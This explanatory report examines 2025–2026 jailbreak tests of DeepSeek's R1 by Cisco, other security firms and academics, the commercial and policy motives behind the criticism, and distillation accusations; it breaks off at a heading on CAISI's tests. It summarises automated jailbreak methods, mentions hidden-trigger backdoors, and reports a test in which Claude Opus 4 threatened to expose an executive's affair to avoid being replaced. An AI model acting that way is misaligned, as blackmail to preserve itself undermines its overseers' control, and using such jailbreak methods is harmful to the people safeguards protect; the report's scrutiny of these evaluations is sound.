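On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Cisco reported that its researchers had jailbroken the model on all 50 harmful requests they tried, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on 48 of them. By mid-February at least six other security firms had published damaging findings about DeepSeek, although two of them had tested smaller distilled models rather than R1. Academic researchers agreed that R1 was easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's reasoning models, but those who also tested other open models did not find R1 worse than those.

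### Cisco's 50 requests

Cisco's researchers came from Robust Intelligence, an AI security company that Cisco bought in 2024, and worked with colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania. They drew their 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 requests. According to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*, the collection covers cybercrime, misinformation, chemical weapons, copyright violations, harassment, illegal activities and general harm. A program searched for a wording of each request that the model would answer. The researchers used software to detect refusals and had people verify the jailbreaks.

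The researchers set each model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to 0. At that setting the model picks the most likely word each time, so anyone repeating the test should get nearly the same answers. The assessment cost less than $50. It used 50 harmful requests, and a single program produced all the attacks. Fortune (2025) incorrectly reported that the researchers had used 50 common jailbreak prompts.

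Cisco ran the same test on five American models and published the results as a chart. The counts, intervals and paired tests below are calculated from the chart's percentages.

| Model | Developer | Jailbroken | 95% interval | Paired test against R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 50 of 50 (100%) | 93–100% | |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 48 of 50 (96%) | 87–99% | p = 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 43 of 50 (86%) | 74–93% | p = 0.016 |
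| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 32 of 50 (64%) | 50–76% | p < 0.001 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 18 of 50 (36%) | 24–50% | p < 0.001 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 13 of 50 (26%) | 16–40% | p < 0.001 |

TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* gives the figures for o1-preview and Llama, and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives the one for Claude. TechRadar garbled the name of the model that scored 86%, but a commenter on Cisco's post gave the same figure for ChatGPT, which fits GPT-4o. Gemini's figure, 64%, is the least certain because it comes from HackSignal's *DeepSeek AI Model Shows Critical Security Flaws in Cisco Testing*, which gets Claude's figure wrong, though 64% is within the range SecurityWeek reported.

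All 50 attacks on R1 succeeded, which is consistent with a true attack success rate anywhere from about 93% to 100%. If the true rate were 93%, the researchers would still have had a 2.7% chance of seeing 50 successes in a row.

The paired test assumes that every model got the same 50 requests. R1 answered all of them, so it differs from another model only on the requests that model blocked, which were two for Llama and seven for GPT-4o. Cisco's result clearly distinguishes R1 from o1-preview, Claude and Gemini, and probably from GPT-4o, but does not distinguish it from Llama.

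Cisco, however, wrote that R1's failure "contrasts starkly" with other leading models, which had shown "at least partial resistance". Llama had resisted only two requests. Futurism wrote that Llama had failed almost as badly as R1, and CX Today read Cisco's chart as showing that R1 was not considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o.

### One attack, and any affirmative answer

Cisco counted any affirmative answer as a success, which is risky when the attack is automated. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute FAR.AI, found that a program rewriting a harmful request sometimes makes it harmless, and that grading software may still count the answer as a success. Cisco's human checkers should have caught many such cases, but Cisco published none of the answers, so outsiders can't tell how strict the checkers were.

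Cisco also used only one attack. Murphy and colleagues tried about a dozen and found that the differences between models varied a lot from attack to attack. Two Cisco researchers, Conley and Chang (2026), similarly wrote in *Proprietary Problems* that the success rate of single-message attacks alone may not be enough to base security decisions on, because the models ranked differently when an attacker could continue the conversation.

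Each request cost less than a dollar to test, so the sample could easily have included all 400 requests in HarmBench. If R1 had answered all of them, the lower bound of its confidence interval would have risen from 93% to 99%. The 50 requests used were spread over seven categories, and about seven per category is too few to tell whether R1 was worse on chemical weapons than on copyright. The headline rate also gives equal weight to reproducing copyrighted text and providing instructions for a weapon.

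Cisco said o1 blocked most attacks with its "model guardrails". But Cisco could access OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's models only through services those companies control, so its figures for these models may reflect the companies' filters as well as the models' training.

### What the other firms tested

Qualys, a security company, published its findings on the same day as Cisco. It tested a distilled model with 8 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had made by training a small Llama model on R1's outputs. *DeepSeek Failed Over Half of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI* (Bachwani, 2025) presented the findings as an analysis of DeepSeek's "flagship reasoning model", though R1 is about 84 times larger than the model Qualys tested. The distilled model failed 58% of 885 jailbreak attempts and 61% of 891 other tests on matters ranging from hate speech to factual errors. Qualys didn't test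 the original Llama model or any other model for comparison, so its figures can't show what DeepSeek's training changed.

Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, also used one of the largest distilled models. Its report, *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*, said there was no reason to think the web versions would respond differently. The team tried three known jailbreak techniques in seven scenarios and showed examples of the output. It reported "significant bypass rates" but gave no figures. It had chosen two of the techniques because they worked on other companies' models, and it ran no comparison, so its results don't show that DeepSeek's model was weaker than theirs.

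The threat intelligence firm KELA published first, on 27 January. Its *DeepSeek R1 Exposed* (2025) reported that jailbreaks from 2023 still worked on DeepSeek's own chatbot. OpenAI had since blocked one of them in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, at least in its original wording. This is decent evidence that DeepSeek had not done the routine work of training its model against publicly known attacks. But KELA did not say how many attempts it made. It also presented a table of OpenAI employees' contact details and salaries as a privacy violation, though it noted that the data was apparently invented.

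The most quoted ratio came from the Boston company Enkrypt AI (2025), which said in a press release that R1 was 11 times as likely as o1 to generate harmful content. The company's attacks on R1 succeeded in 45% of its harmful-content tests, which implies a rate of about 4% for o1. But Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025) put R1's rate at only 2.5 times that of GPT-4o, which implies 18% for GPT-4o. R1 failed 78% of the insecure-code tests, 4.5 times o1's rate and 1.25 times GPT-4o's. On bias, the report found R1 similar to both OpenAI models, while the press release mentioned only that it was three times as biased as Claude 3 Opus.

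Enkrypt AI did not state how many tests it ran or which version of R1 it used. Its examples were also weaker than it described. According to the press release, R1 had written a persuasive recruitment blog for terrorists, but the answer printed in the report is an article about how extremist groups recruit people, with a title and introduction about countering them.

Adversa AI, which tests AI systems for clients, tried four attacks on seven models. Its *AI Red Teaming Reasoning LLM US vs China* (2025) reported that all four worked on R1 and none worked on o1, o3-mini or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four also worked on an experimental Google model, Gemini Flash 2 Thinking. Four attacks, each with a single harmful request, are too few to rank the models, and the company's text and table give different counts of the models that two of the attacks defeated. Another firm, AppSOC, ran 6,400 tests on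 "a version of" R1, according to ITPro Today's *DeepSeek AI Fails Multiple Security Tests, Raising Red Flag for Businesses* (2025). HotHardware's *DeepSeek Test Exposes A Nightmare Of Security And Harmful Content Flaws* put the model's failure rate on jailbreaks at 91%.

| Firm | Version tested | Size of test | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KELA | DeepSeek's chatbot | Selected examples | No rate | A few examples on ChatGPT |
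| Unit 42 | Large distilled model | Seven scenarios | No rate | None |
| Enkrypt AI | Not stated | Not stated | 45% harmful content, 78% insecure code | o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus |
| Qualys | Distilled, 8 billion parameters | 885 jailbreak attempts | 58% | None |
| Adversa AI | R1, size not stated | Four attacks | Four of four | Six models |

Ten months later, CrowdStrike studied a different problem in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It tested whether politically sensitive topics made R1 write worse code for an ordinary user. The firm ran the full 671-billion-parameter model without DeepSeek's filters. It combined 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of a phrase about whom the code was for, and sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. R1 wrote code with security flaws in 19% of cases when the prompt had no such phrase,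 and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) pointed out that a Western open model had scored 16% without such a phrase, close to R1's score. He suspected that CrowdStrike had picked an especially bad case, since it gave a figure for Tibetan control systems but not for Tibet, Taiwan or Hong Kong in general. His suspicion has some statistical support. Each version of the phrase got 250 responses, so 27.2% represents 68 of them. If the 19% also comes from 250 responses, a gap that wide would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and with 120 phrases to compare, around six could pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

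CrowdStrike said that several phrases had statistically significant effects, including mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. If nearly all the significant phrases were ones the CCP objects to, chance is an unlikely explanation, but checking that would require the rate for every phrase. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. Representative Darin LaHood, the sponsor of a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, nevertheless told Politico that the research showed the CCP would use "any tool at its disposal" against American security.

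### The firms' interest

Most of these firms sell protection against the faults they reported. Cisco said in its post that its method resembled the testing in its product AI Defense, and stressed the importance of "third-party guardrails", filters that a customer buys from someone other than the model's developer. Enkrypt AI's chief executive called for guardrails and continuous monitoring, both of which his company offers. Qualys used its post to introduce a new product with a 30-day trial. KELA promoted its testing platform, Adversa AI invited readers to book a demonstration, and Unit 42 recommended Palo Alto Networks' products.

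A company that sells filters gains when customers distrust every model, so its commercial interest doesn't favour American models as such. Cisco's chart showed Meta's model doing nearly as badly as DeepSeek's. Filters also meet a real need. Cisco's DJ Sampath told *Wired*, in remarks that Futurism quoted, that jailbreaks become serious when companies build these models into important systems, where they increase legal and business risk.

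R1 was the biggest technology story of the week, and a post about it would reach far more potential customers than another post about Llama. A firm whose tests had found R1 reasonably robust would have had less reason to publish. The published results would then look worse than the average of all tests run, even if each firm had tested honestly. The commercial interest is easiest to see in the choice of headline. Enkrypt AI had ratios of 11, 6 and 2.5 for harmful content, and put the 11 in its title.

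### Did academic tests agree?

The largest academic comparison was *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California's Santa Cruz and Berkeley campuses. Two of its eight authors worked at Cisco and a Cisco award paid for part of the research, so it was not fully independent of the company, but its findings were less damning than Cisco's post. The researchers tested 810 jailbreak prompts on the full R1 and four other models. The attack success rate was 73.9% for R1, 74.6% for its 70-billion-parameter distilled version, 82.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 and 84.6% for DeepSeek's earlier V3. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, at 56.6%.

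R1 was therefore the hardest of the four open models to jailbreak, and with 810 prompts, its eight-point lead over Llama is unlikely to be due to chance. The lower rate doesn't contradict Cisco's 100%, because Zhou and colleagues used a fixed set of prompts, while Cisco's program searched for wordings that worked. But R1's place among its rivals differs between the two tests, and the larger test gives less reason to single it out from other open models.

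R1 looked worse on harmful requests made without a jailbreak. Zhou and colleagues judged 93% of its responses unsafe when they asked for help with cyberattacks, compared with 73% for Llama 3.3 and 19% for o3-mini. On a much broader set of 5,694 requests, the figures were 48%, 47% and 30%. They also found that R1's intermediate reasoning, which users can see, sometimes contained the harmful information even when R1 refused in its final answer.

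Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), at Mondragon University and the University of Seville, reported a far wider gap in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*. They sent 1,260 harmful prompts to DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled model and to a test version of o3-mini that OpenAI let them use before its release. They confirmed 151 unsafe answers from DeepSeek's model (12%) and 15 from o3-mini (1.2%). But OpenAI's service had rejected 565 of the prompts, apparently before they reached o3-mini, and the researchers counted each rejection as a safe answer. They acknowledged that they had compared OpenAI's whole system with DeepSeek's model alone.

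Of the 695 prompts that got through the filter, o3-mini answered 15 (2.2%) unsafely. That is still low, but the filter had probably removed the most blatant requests, and nobody knows how o3-mini would have handled those without it. A fairer comparison is with GPT-4o, which the same group had tested earlier on the same prompts, when OpenAI had no such filter in place. Before any human check, the grading software had marked 79 of GPT-4o's answers as unsafe and 161 of the distilled model's, a twofold gap compared with the tenfold gap for o3-mini.

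Enkrypt AI's ratios follow the same pattern, with R1 doing 11 times as badly as o1 and 2.5 times as badly as GPT-4o. In January 2025 OpenAI's newest reasoning models were unusually hard to jailbreak, but GPT-4o, still one of its main products, was not. A critic could make R1 look ten times as bad as OpenAI's technology or twice as bad by choosing which OpenAI model to compare it with.

Murphy and colleagues compared the full R1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro and concluded that it was "somewhat less robust" to jailbreaks, with an especially large gap on non-violent crimes such as fraud. CAISI later also found DeepSeek's models easier to jailbreak than American ones. Cisco's finding that R1 is easier to jailbreak holds up well when R1 is compared with closed American models, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the attack and the comparison model.

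### Did cheap training weaken R1's safeguards?

Cisco suggested that R1 did badly because DeepSeek's low-cost training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". It named three methods: reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers; training the model to check its own reasoning; and distillation. Cisco did not compare a model before and after such training, which would be needed to test this explanation. Its chart also fits the explanation poorly, because o1-preview, a reasoning model, did best, while Llama 3.1, which is not one, did almost as badly as R1. One reader commented under the post that DeepSeek had perhaps just put little effort into safety.

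Zhou and colleagues came closer to the right comparison by testing R1 against V3, since DeepSeek built both on the same base model. R1 resisted jailbreaks better than V3 by about 11 points and gave fewer unsafe answers on the broad set of requests. It did worse on cyberattacks, and much worse when asked to run harmful code, where 50% of its responses were unsafe, compared with 18% of V3's. Distillation had a more consistent effect. The distilled model, which DeepSeek made by retraining Llama 3.3, gave more unsafe responses than the original Llama on all four sets of harmful requests without jailbreaks, though it too resisted jailbreaks better.

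Reasoning training therefore seems to have weakened some safeguards and strengthened others. These results don't isolate the effect of a small budget, because V3 was also a low-cost model.

In CrowdStrike's study, R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its reasoning, while Western models almost always complied. CrowdStrike ran the weights without any filter, so the refusals must have come from training. DeepSeek's methods could evidently produce a model that refuses, which makes the reader's explanation more plausible than Cisco's.

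## What were American companies asking for when they criticised DeepSeek?

Anthropic and OpenAI both criticised DeepSeek in March 2025 while asking the US government for favourable policies. The White House had invited advice on its planned AI Action Plan, and each company replied with a long list of proposals. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports and more government testing of AI models. OpenAI proposed banning some Chinese models from allied countries' data centres, and also asked for relief from American state laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted work. Some of these requests follow from the safety criticism, but the case for others did not depend on whether R1 refused harmful questions.

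| Claim about DeepSeek in 2025 | Made by | Request in the same document | Does the claim support the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 answered most questions about biological weapons | Anthropic, March | Government testing of foreign and domestic models | Yes |
| DeepSeek's models carry the same risks as American ones, without the measures that reduce them | Clark, June | Chip export controls, testing by CAISI, faster federal use of AI | Mainly the testing |
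| The CCP could force DeepSeek to do harm through its models | Lehane, March | A ban in allied data centres, tests for back doors | Yes, if the risk is real |
| DeepSeek shows that the American lead is narrow | Lehane, March | Relief from state AI laws, freedom to train on copyrighted work | It concerns competition, not safety |

### Anthropic on testing and chips

In its filing, Anthropic put the finding about R1 and biological weapons in a section on government testing. It asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), give the government classified computers to run evaluations, and build a team that understood both AI and national security. The finding supports these requests well, because a government laboratory could have checked it.

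The next section of the filing concerns chips and doesn't mention R1. Anthropic wanted the government to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2024 for sale to China. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 for the first stage of training but very good at generating text. That strength matters for reasoning models because developers train them partly by having them write many attempts at a problem and rewarding the good ones. Anthropic also proposed more money for export enforcement and a lower limit on the chips that buyers in some countries could order without review, which was then 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million.

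Amodei had made the case for chip controls on 29 January, nine days after R1's release, in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027 and take millions of chips to build. He expected American companies to have those chips, and argued that if China had them too, it could put more of its talent and money into military uses and perhaps take the lead. The United States and its allies might gain a lasting advantage if China couldn't get them.

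DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei thought China could hide purchases of that size but not of $100 billion, and that R1 therefore didn't show that the export controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same day, argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Amodei argued that DeepSeek had not been much shorter of chips than its American rivals, so scarcity was not the main reason for its inventiveness. His argument relies heavily on the figure of 50,000, which he admitted might not be true.

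Amodei didn't mention R1's answers to dangerous questions in his essay, and his argument doesn't depend on them. By his reasoning, a Chinese model that refused all such questions would still be a problem if it gave China a military advantage. He also wrote that he didn't see DeepSeek's researchers "themselves as adversaries". In June, Clark presented R1's refusal counts together with the case for chip controls. The counts made the controls seem more urgent but didn't give a separate reason for them.

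### OpenAI on bans, state laws and copyright

Lehane compared DeepSeek to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and warned against building critical infrastructure on its models. His proposed ban relied on a rule from January 2025 that sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy American chips. OpenAI wanted more countries in the top tier. It suggested that data centres in that tier could be required to stop using Chinese-made equipment and Chinese models "that violate user privacy and create security risks".

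OpenAI's proposal covered data centres, not people's own computers, so the Internet Governance Project, which studies internet policy, overstated it by describing it as OpenAI urging the government to ban its Chinese competitor. But companies usually run large models in data centres, so a ban that included downloaded weights could have shut R1 out of much of the commercial market. The privacy argument wouldn't justify banning downloaded weights, because they don't send data to China.

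OpenAI's filing clearly shows its commercial interest. Lehane described the world outside China and its few allies as the "Total Addressable Market", a term from sales planning, and wanted any controls on model weights to promote American models over Chinese ones. He also asked the US government to remove the caps on how much computing power each country could buy. Anthropic wanted stricter rules for some of the same buyers, so DeepSeek's success did not lead the two companies to support the same chip policy.

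Within the United States, OpenAI proposed protecting companies from state laws if they voluntarily shared information about risks with the federal government. Lehane counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year. He argued that such laws give China an advantage because they are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. He cited SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024, as an example of a state rule from which participating companies should be exempt.

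This request fits awkwardly with the complaint that DeepSeek's models are unsafe, because participation in OpenAI's proposed federal scheme was to be "purely voluntary". A company that stayed out would have had no new federal safety duties under the scheme. Still, OpenAI could reasonably prefer one federal system to fifty state ones, and it did propose common standards for protecting powerful models.

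OpenAI also cited DeepSeek in its argument about copyright. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers could train on any data and American ones lost their "fair use" of copyrighted material, "the race for AI is effectively over." Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, noticed the same pattern in the requests on copyright and state laws. The argument relies on DeepSeek being a strong competitor, whether or not its models are dangerous.

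### Did Cisco's test support OpenAI's claim?

Cisco's jailbreak test was the only test OpenAI cited when it criticised DeepSeek's safety. Lehane linked to the test when he wrote that DeepSeek's models "more willingly generate how-to's" for crimes such as identity fraud and intellectual property theft.

Cisco's post did not mention fraud or intellectual property theft. Some of its 50 requests may have concerned fraud, because HarmBench covers cybercrime and illegal activities. HarmBench also covers copyright violations, as SecurityWeek noted, but reproducing copyrighted text is different from explaining how to steal intellectual property. Cisco's sample may not have included copyright requests at all, because Cisco said that HarmBench had seven categories and that its sample covered six. Cisco published none of R1's answers, so a reader who followed OpenAI's link could not find an example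 of R1 explaining how to commit either crime.

When OpenAI called DeepSeek's models "more willing", it also didn't say which models it was comparing them with. Cisco's attacks worked on R1 every time, on OpenAI's GPT-4o 86% of the time and on its o1-preview 26% of the time. The claim therefore holds against both OpenAI models, but only narrowly against GPT-4o, and only under jailbreaks.

Lehane went further and said the how-to's reflected the CCP's view that violating American intellectual property is "a feature, not a flaw". He offered no evidence for this, and Cisco's results give good reason to doubt it. Meta's Llama 3.1 was jailbroken almost as often as R1, which the party's attitude to American intellectual property can't explain. OpenAI could accurately have said that R1 was much easier to jailbreak than o1-preview.

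### Does the Chinese state control DeepSeek?

OpenAI gave no source for calling DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". The Internet Governance Project replied that DeepSeek is not subsidized and that the state doesn't control its use, but it gave no source either. It also accused OpenAI of confusing DeepSeek's downloadable model with its app.

DeepSeek's known ties to the state are weaker than OpenAI's wording suggests. It began in a private hedge fund, though it is subject to China's intelligence law and its models repeat official positions. In his essay, Amodei described DeepSeek's staff as smart, curious researchers who are "beholden to an authoritarian government". His description is closer to the evidence, which shows that the state has power over the company but doesn't show that officials run or fund it.

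That power makes OpenAI's forecast possible. Officials could order DeepSeek to give a future model a back door, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger occurs. Clark cited Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", models with such back doors, as evidence that some risks are difficult to find by testing. If so, passing tests wouldn't prove a Chinese model safe, and buyers would have to decide partly on how much they trust its developer.

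The same reasoning would count against any Chinese model, however well it did on tests. The Internet Governance Project pointed out that no major breach of American security attributed to China had relied on Chinese-owned apps or equipment. That is a fair point, but past incidents are a weaker guide to the risk from AI agents, which can act on a company's systems in ways that a phone app usually can't. OpenAI did ask the government to test foreign models for back doors, which would have given some evidence for or against its fear. But it proposed the ban in the same filing, before anyone had run those tests.

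### Was the criticism only commercial?

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* noted that neither company's filing discussed how open models could threaten its business of selling access to closed ones. The omission was important because R1 cost a small fraction of o1's price, and officials reading the two warnings about it would have been better informed if they had known how much business the companies stood to lose.

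Both companies also wanted to sell more to the government. OpenAI asked the government to approve AI tools faster, with American incorporation as one possible criterion. Clark told Congress that all 18 US intelligence agencies used Anthropic's Claude Gov models, and asked for ways for agencies to buy directly from AI developers.

Still, commercial motives alone don't explain Anthropic's position well. In its March filing, the company disclosed worrying gains in the biological capabilities of its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked for tests of powerful models "foreign or domestic", and said developers like itself should have to test for critical national security risks if evidence of them emerged. The filing contained no request to ban DeepSeek. The tests would have burdened Anthropic less than some rivals, because it already had a voluntary testing agreement with the government, but they could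 also have produced embarrassing findings about Claude.

Clark volunteered one such finding to Congress in June. Anthropic had given Claude Opus 4 the role of an assistant at a fictional company, with access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive kept the model running. Clark said models from every major developer behaved similarly in tests. He also used the example against China, saying without giving evidence that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". Still, a company that only wanted to make DeepSeek look bad would probably not have disclosed its own model's attempted blackmail.

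Amodei had also argued for chip controls a few weeks before R1, in an article with Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, so his support for them didn't begin as a response to a new competitor. That doesn't show he was disinterested, because Anthropic already stood to gain from weaker Chinese competition.

He also had a safety reason for wanting America to stay ahead. In the ChinaTalk interview, he accepted the common objection that if America slowed down to deal with AI's dangers, China would overtake it. A larger lead would give America room to slow down. The argument is coherent, but it also favours Anthropic's business, so it's impossible to tell from the requests alone which motive mattered more.

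### The companies that offered R1 to customers

Other American companies responded very differently. Google also sells closed models, so it had much the same commercial reason to criticise DeepSeek, but The Decoder found no mention of DeepSeek in Google's filing. The filing dealt with copyright and the burden of chip export rules on American cloud providers.

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia offered R1 to customers within days of its release. They earn money when people run models on their servers or chips, so a capable free model brings them business. Microsoft was also OpenAI's partner and was helping it investigate whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data improperly, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). Microsoft said it had evaluated R1's safety and had its own testers attack the model before offering it.

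A commenter on Cisco's post asked why Nvidia and Amazon had announced R1 without mentioning the dangers Cisco described, and guessed that Nvidia had added its own filters. This is plausible, because a host can add system-level safeguards. A host can also keep customers' data out of China. In May 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the company didn't let its employees use DeepSeek's app, citing the storage of data in China and the risk of propaganda. Microsoft could ban the app and still host the model without contradicting its concern about data, but hosting didn't remove any slant from training.

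### The accusation that DeepSeek copied American models

By the end of January 2025, DeepSeek had also been accused of copying OpenAI's models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said OpenAI had evidence of this. Developers routinely distil their own models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing products.

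OpenAI gave more detail in a memo to the House committee on China on 12 February 2026, which the Taipei Times story described. OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. The story did not give the number of accounts or requests. It noted that free Chinese models threaten companies that have spent billions of dollars on infrastructure and charge for access.

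Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese companies had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 21% |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% |

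The accounts that Anthropic linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to specific researchers. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would be useful for training a reasoning model. Others asked Claude to grade answers, or to write harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek wanted these alternatives so it could train its models to avoid censored topics.

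This is fairly strong evidence that people at DeepSeek used Claude in ways Anthropic forbids, although outsiders can't inspect the account records. It is much weaker evidence about how DeepSeek became competitive. Anthropic listed DeepSeek first, but the company accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges, and Anthropic gave no dates linking them to a particular model.

Helen Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, considered the evidence of distillation strong. But in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said it was unclear how much distillation had helped Chinese developers and unlikely that it was their main advantage. Distillation can supply training data but can't copy a whole model. She also warned that companies must not use concern about intellectual property as an excuse to withhold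 information about risks, including their safety test results.

The dispute grew in September 2026, when the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling American models (Moon, 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* pointed out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic had measured how much China's AI industry as a whole depended on distillation.

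China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and threatened countermeasures. The ministry said that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. Anthropic had said much the same about the technique. The ministry's reply doesn't address the more serious part of the accusation, which concerns fraudulent accounts and hidden identities.

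Critics also saw OpenAI's complaint as hypocritical, because OpenAI trains on other people's copyrighted work and wants the law to protect that practice. A reader's comment quoted by the Internet Governance Project made this point in 2025. OpenAI has a partial defence, since its customers agree to terms that forbid distillation, whereas authors whose books end up in training data usually have no contract with OpenAI. It had also told the White House that its training doesn't erode the commercial value of the works it uses. DeepSeek's models, by contrast, compete directly with OpenAI's. Many authors would dispute OpenAI's claim about its effect on their work.

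### Do copied models lose their safeguards?

OpenAI and Anthropic both tied distillation to safety. OpenAI told the House committee that safeguards often disappear when someone copies a model's capabilities. Anthropic wrote that models built this way were "unlikely to retain those safeguards", so dangerous abilities could spread without protection. In an April 2026 memo, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, went further and said distillation let foreign companies deliberately remove security protocols, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

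The basic idea is sound, because a model trained on another model's outputs learns from the examples it gets. If those examples are answers to coding and reasoning problems, they contain few refusals of dangerous requests, and they can't contain the filters the original company runs around its model. The new developer has to train its model to refuse such requests and build its own filters. The finished model's safety depends on that work, so a developer that does it well could distil an American model and still produce a safe one.

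Anthropic's post contains no test of a distilled model's safeguards. Zhou and colleagues found mixed results for the Llama model that DeepSeek retrained on R1's outputs. But R1 itself rarely refused requests, so those results don't show what happens when the training examples come from a more cautious model such as Claude.

DeepSeek's later V4 Pro complicates the claim further. It refused plainly worded harmful requests, but attackers got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*. DeepSeek had evidently trained the model to refuse, so the safeguards were weak rather than missing, and distillation is only one possible reason for that weakness.

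Anthropic also used the accusation to support its older request for chip controls. It argued that Chinese companies' progress depended "in significant part" on American models, and that distilling at scale requires advanced chips. In January 2025, Amodei had accepted DeepSeek's account of how it trained its models, credited its talented engineers, and concluded that the controls were working and needed strengthening. The two explanations can both be partly true, but Anthropic used each to argue for the same policy. The administration instead loosened the controls at the end of 2025, when it decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20 that Anthropic had wanted to restrict.

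## What did the US government's evaluations find, and were they fair?

US officials began banning DeepSeek in January 2025, and a House committee called it "a profound threat" in April, but the government did not publish a test of its models until CAISI released its evaluation on 30 September. CAISI found DeepSeek's models far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones. The comparison is useful to a company deciding whether to run DeepSeek's weights itself or use an American service, but it is weaker evidence of how well DeepSeek trained its models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made much stronger claims about the results than CAISI did.

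### The bans and the House report

On 24 January, four days after R1's release, the US Navy told its members not to download or use DeepSeek's model "in any capacity", because of concerns about its "origin and usage". Over the next three weeks, the Pentagon's network agency, NASA, the House of Representatives and the governors of Texas, New York and Virginia also imposed restrictions, according to Inside Government Contracts' *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The reasons officials gave had little to do with jailbreak tests such as Cisco's, which wasn't published until 31 January. Texas's governor warned of "data-harvesting AI", and New York's cited foreign surveillance and censorship.

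In March, Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say* reported that bureaus of the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, had also told staff to keep DeepSeek off their work devices. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek six months after these parts of its own department had banned it.

Concern about data justifies keeping DeepSeek's app off government phones, but it doesn't justify avoiding the model weights. The Navy's wording suggests it meant to forbid the weights too, and if so, it needed a different argument.

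On 16 April 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP reported in *DeepSeek Unmasked* that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure linked to a Chinese military company, slanted its answers to fit CCP propaganda, had very probably distilled American models unlawfully, and appeared to use Nvidia chips that the United States restricts. None of these findings concerns whether the models help people do harm.

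The committee took much of its evidence from outside companies. According to Claims Journal (2025), it relied on the security firm Feroot for its data finding and on OpenAI for its distillation finding. OpenAI told the committee that the "reasoning structures and phrase patterns" in DeepSeek's answers resembled its own, according to *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025). OpenAI was well placed to notice such a resemblance, but it was also DeepSeek's competitor.

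The committee's evidence on chips was an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek used at least 60,000 from Nvidia. That total included H20s, which Nvidia could sell to China without a licence until that same week, so it doesn't show how many chips DeepSeek obtained in breach of the rules.

### CAISI's tests and results

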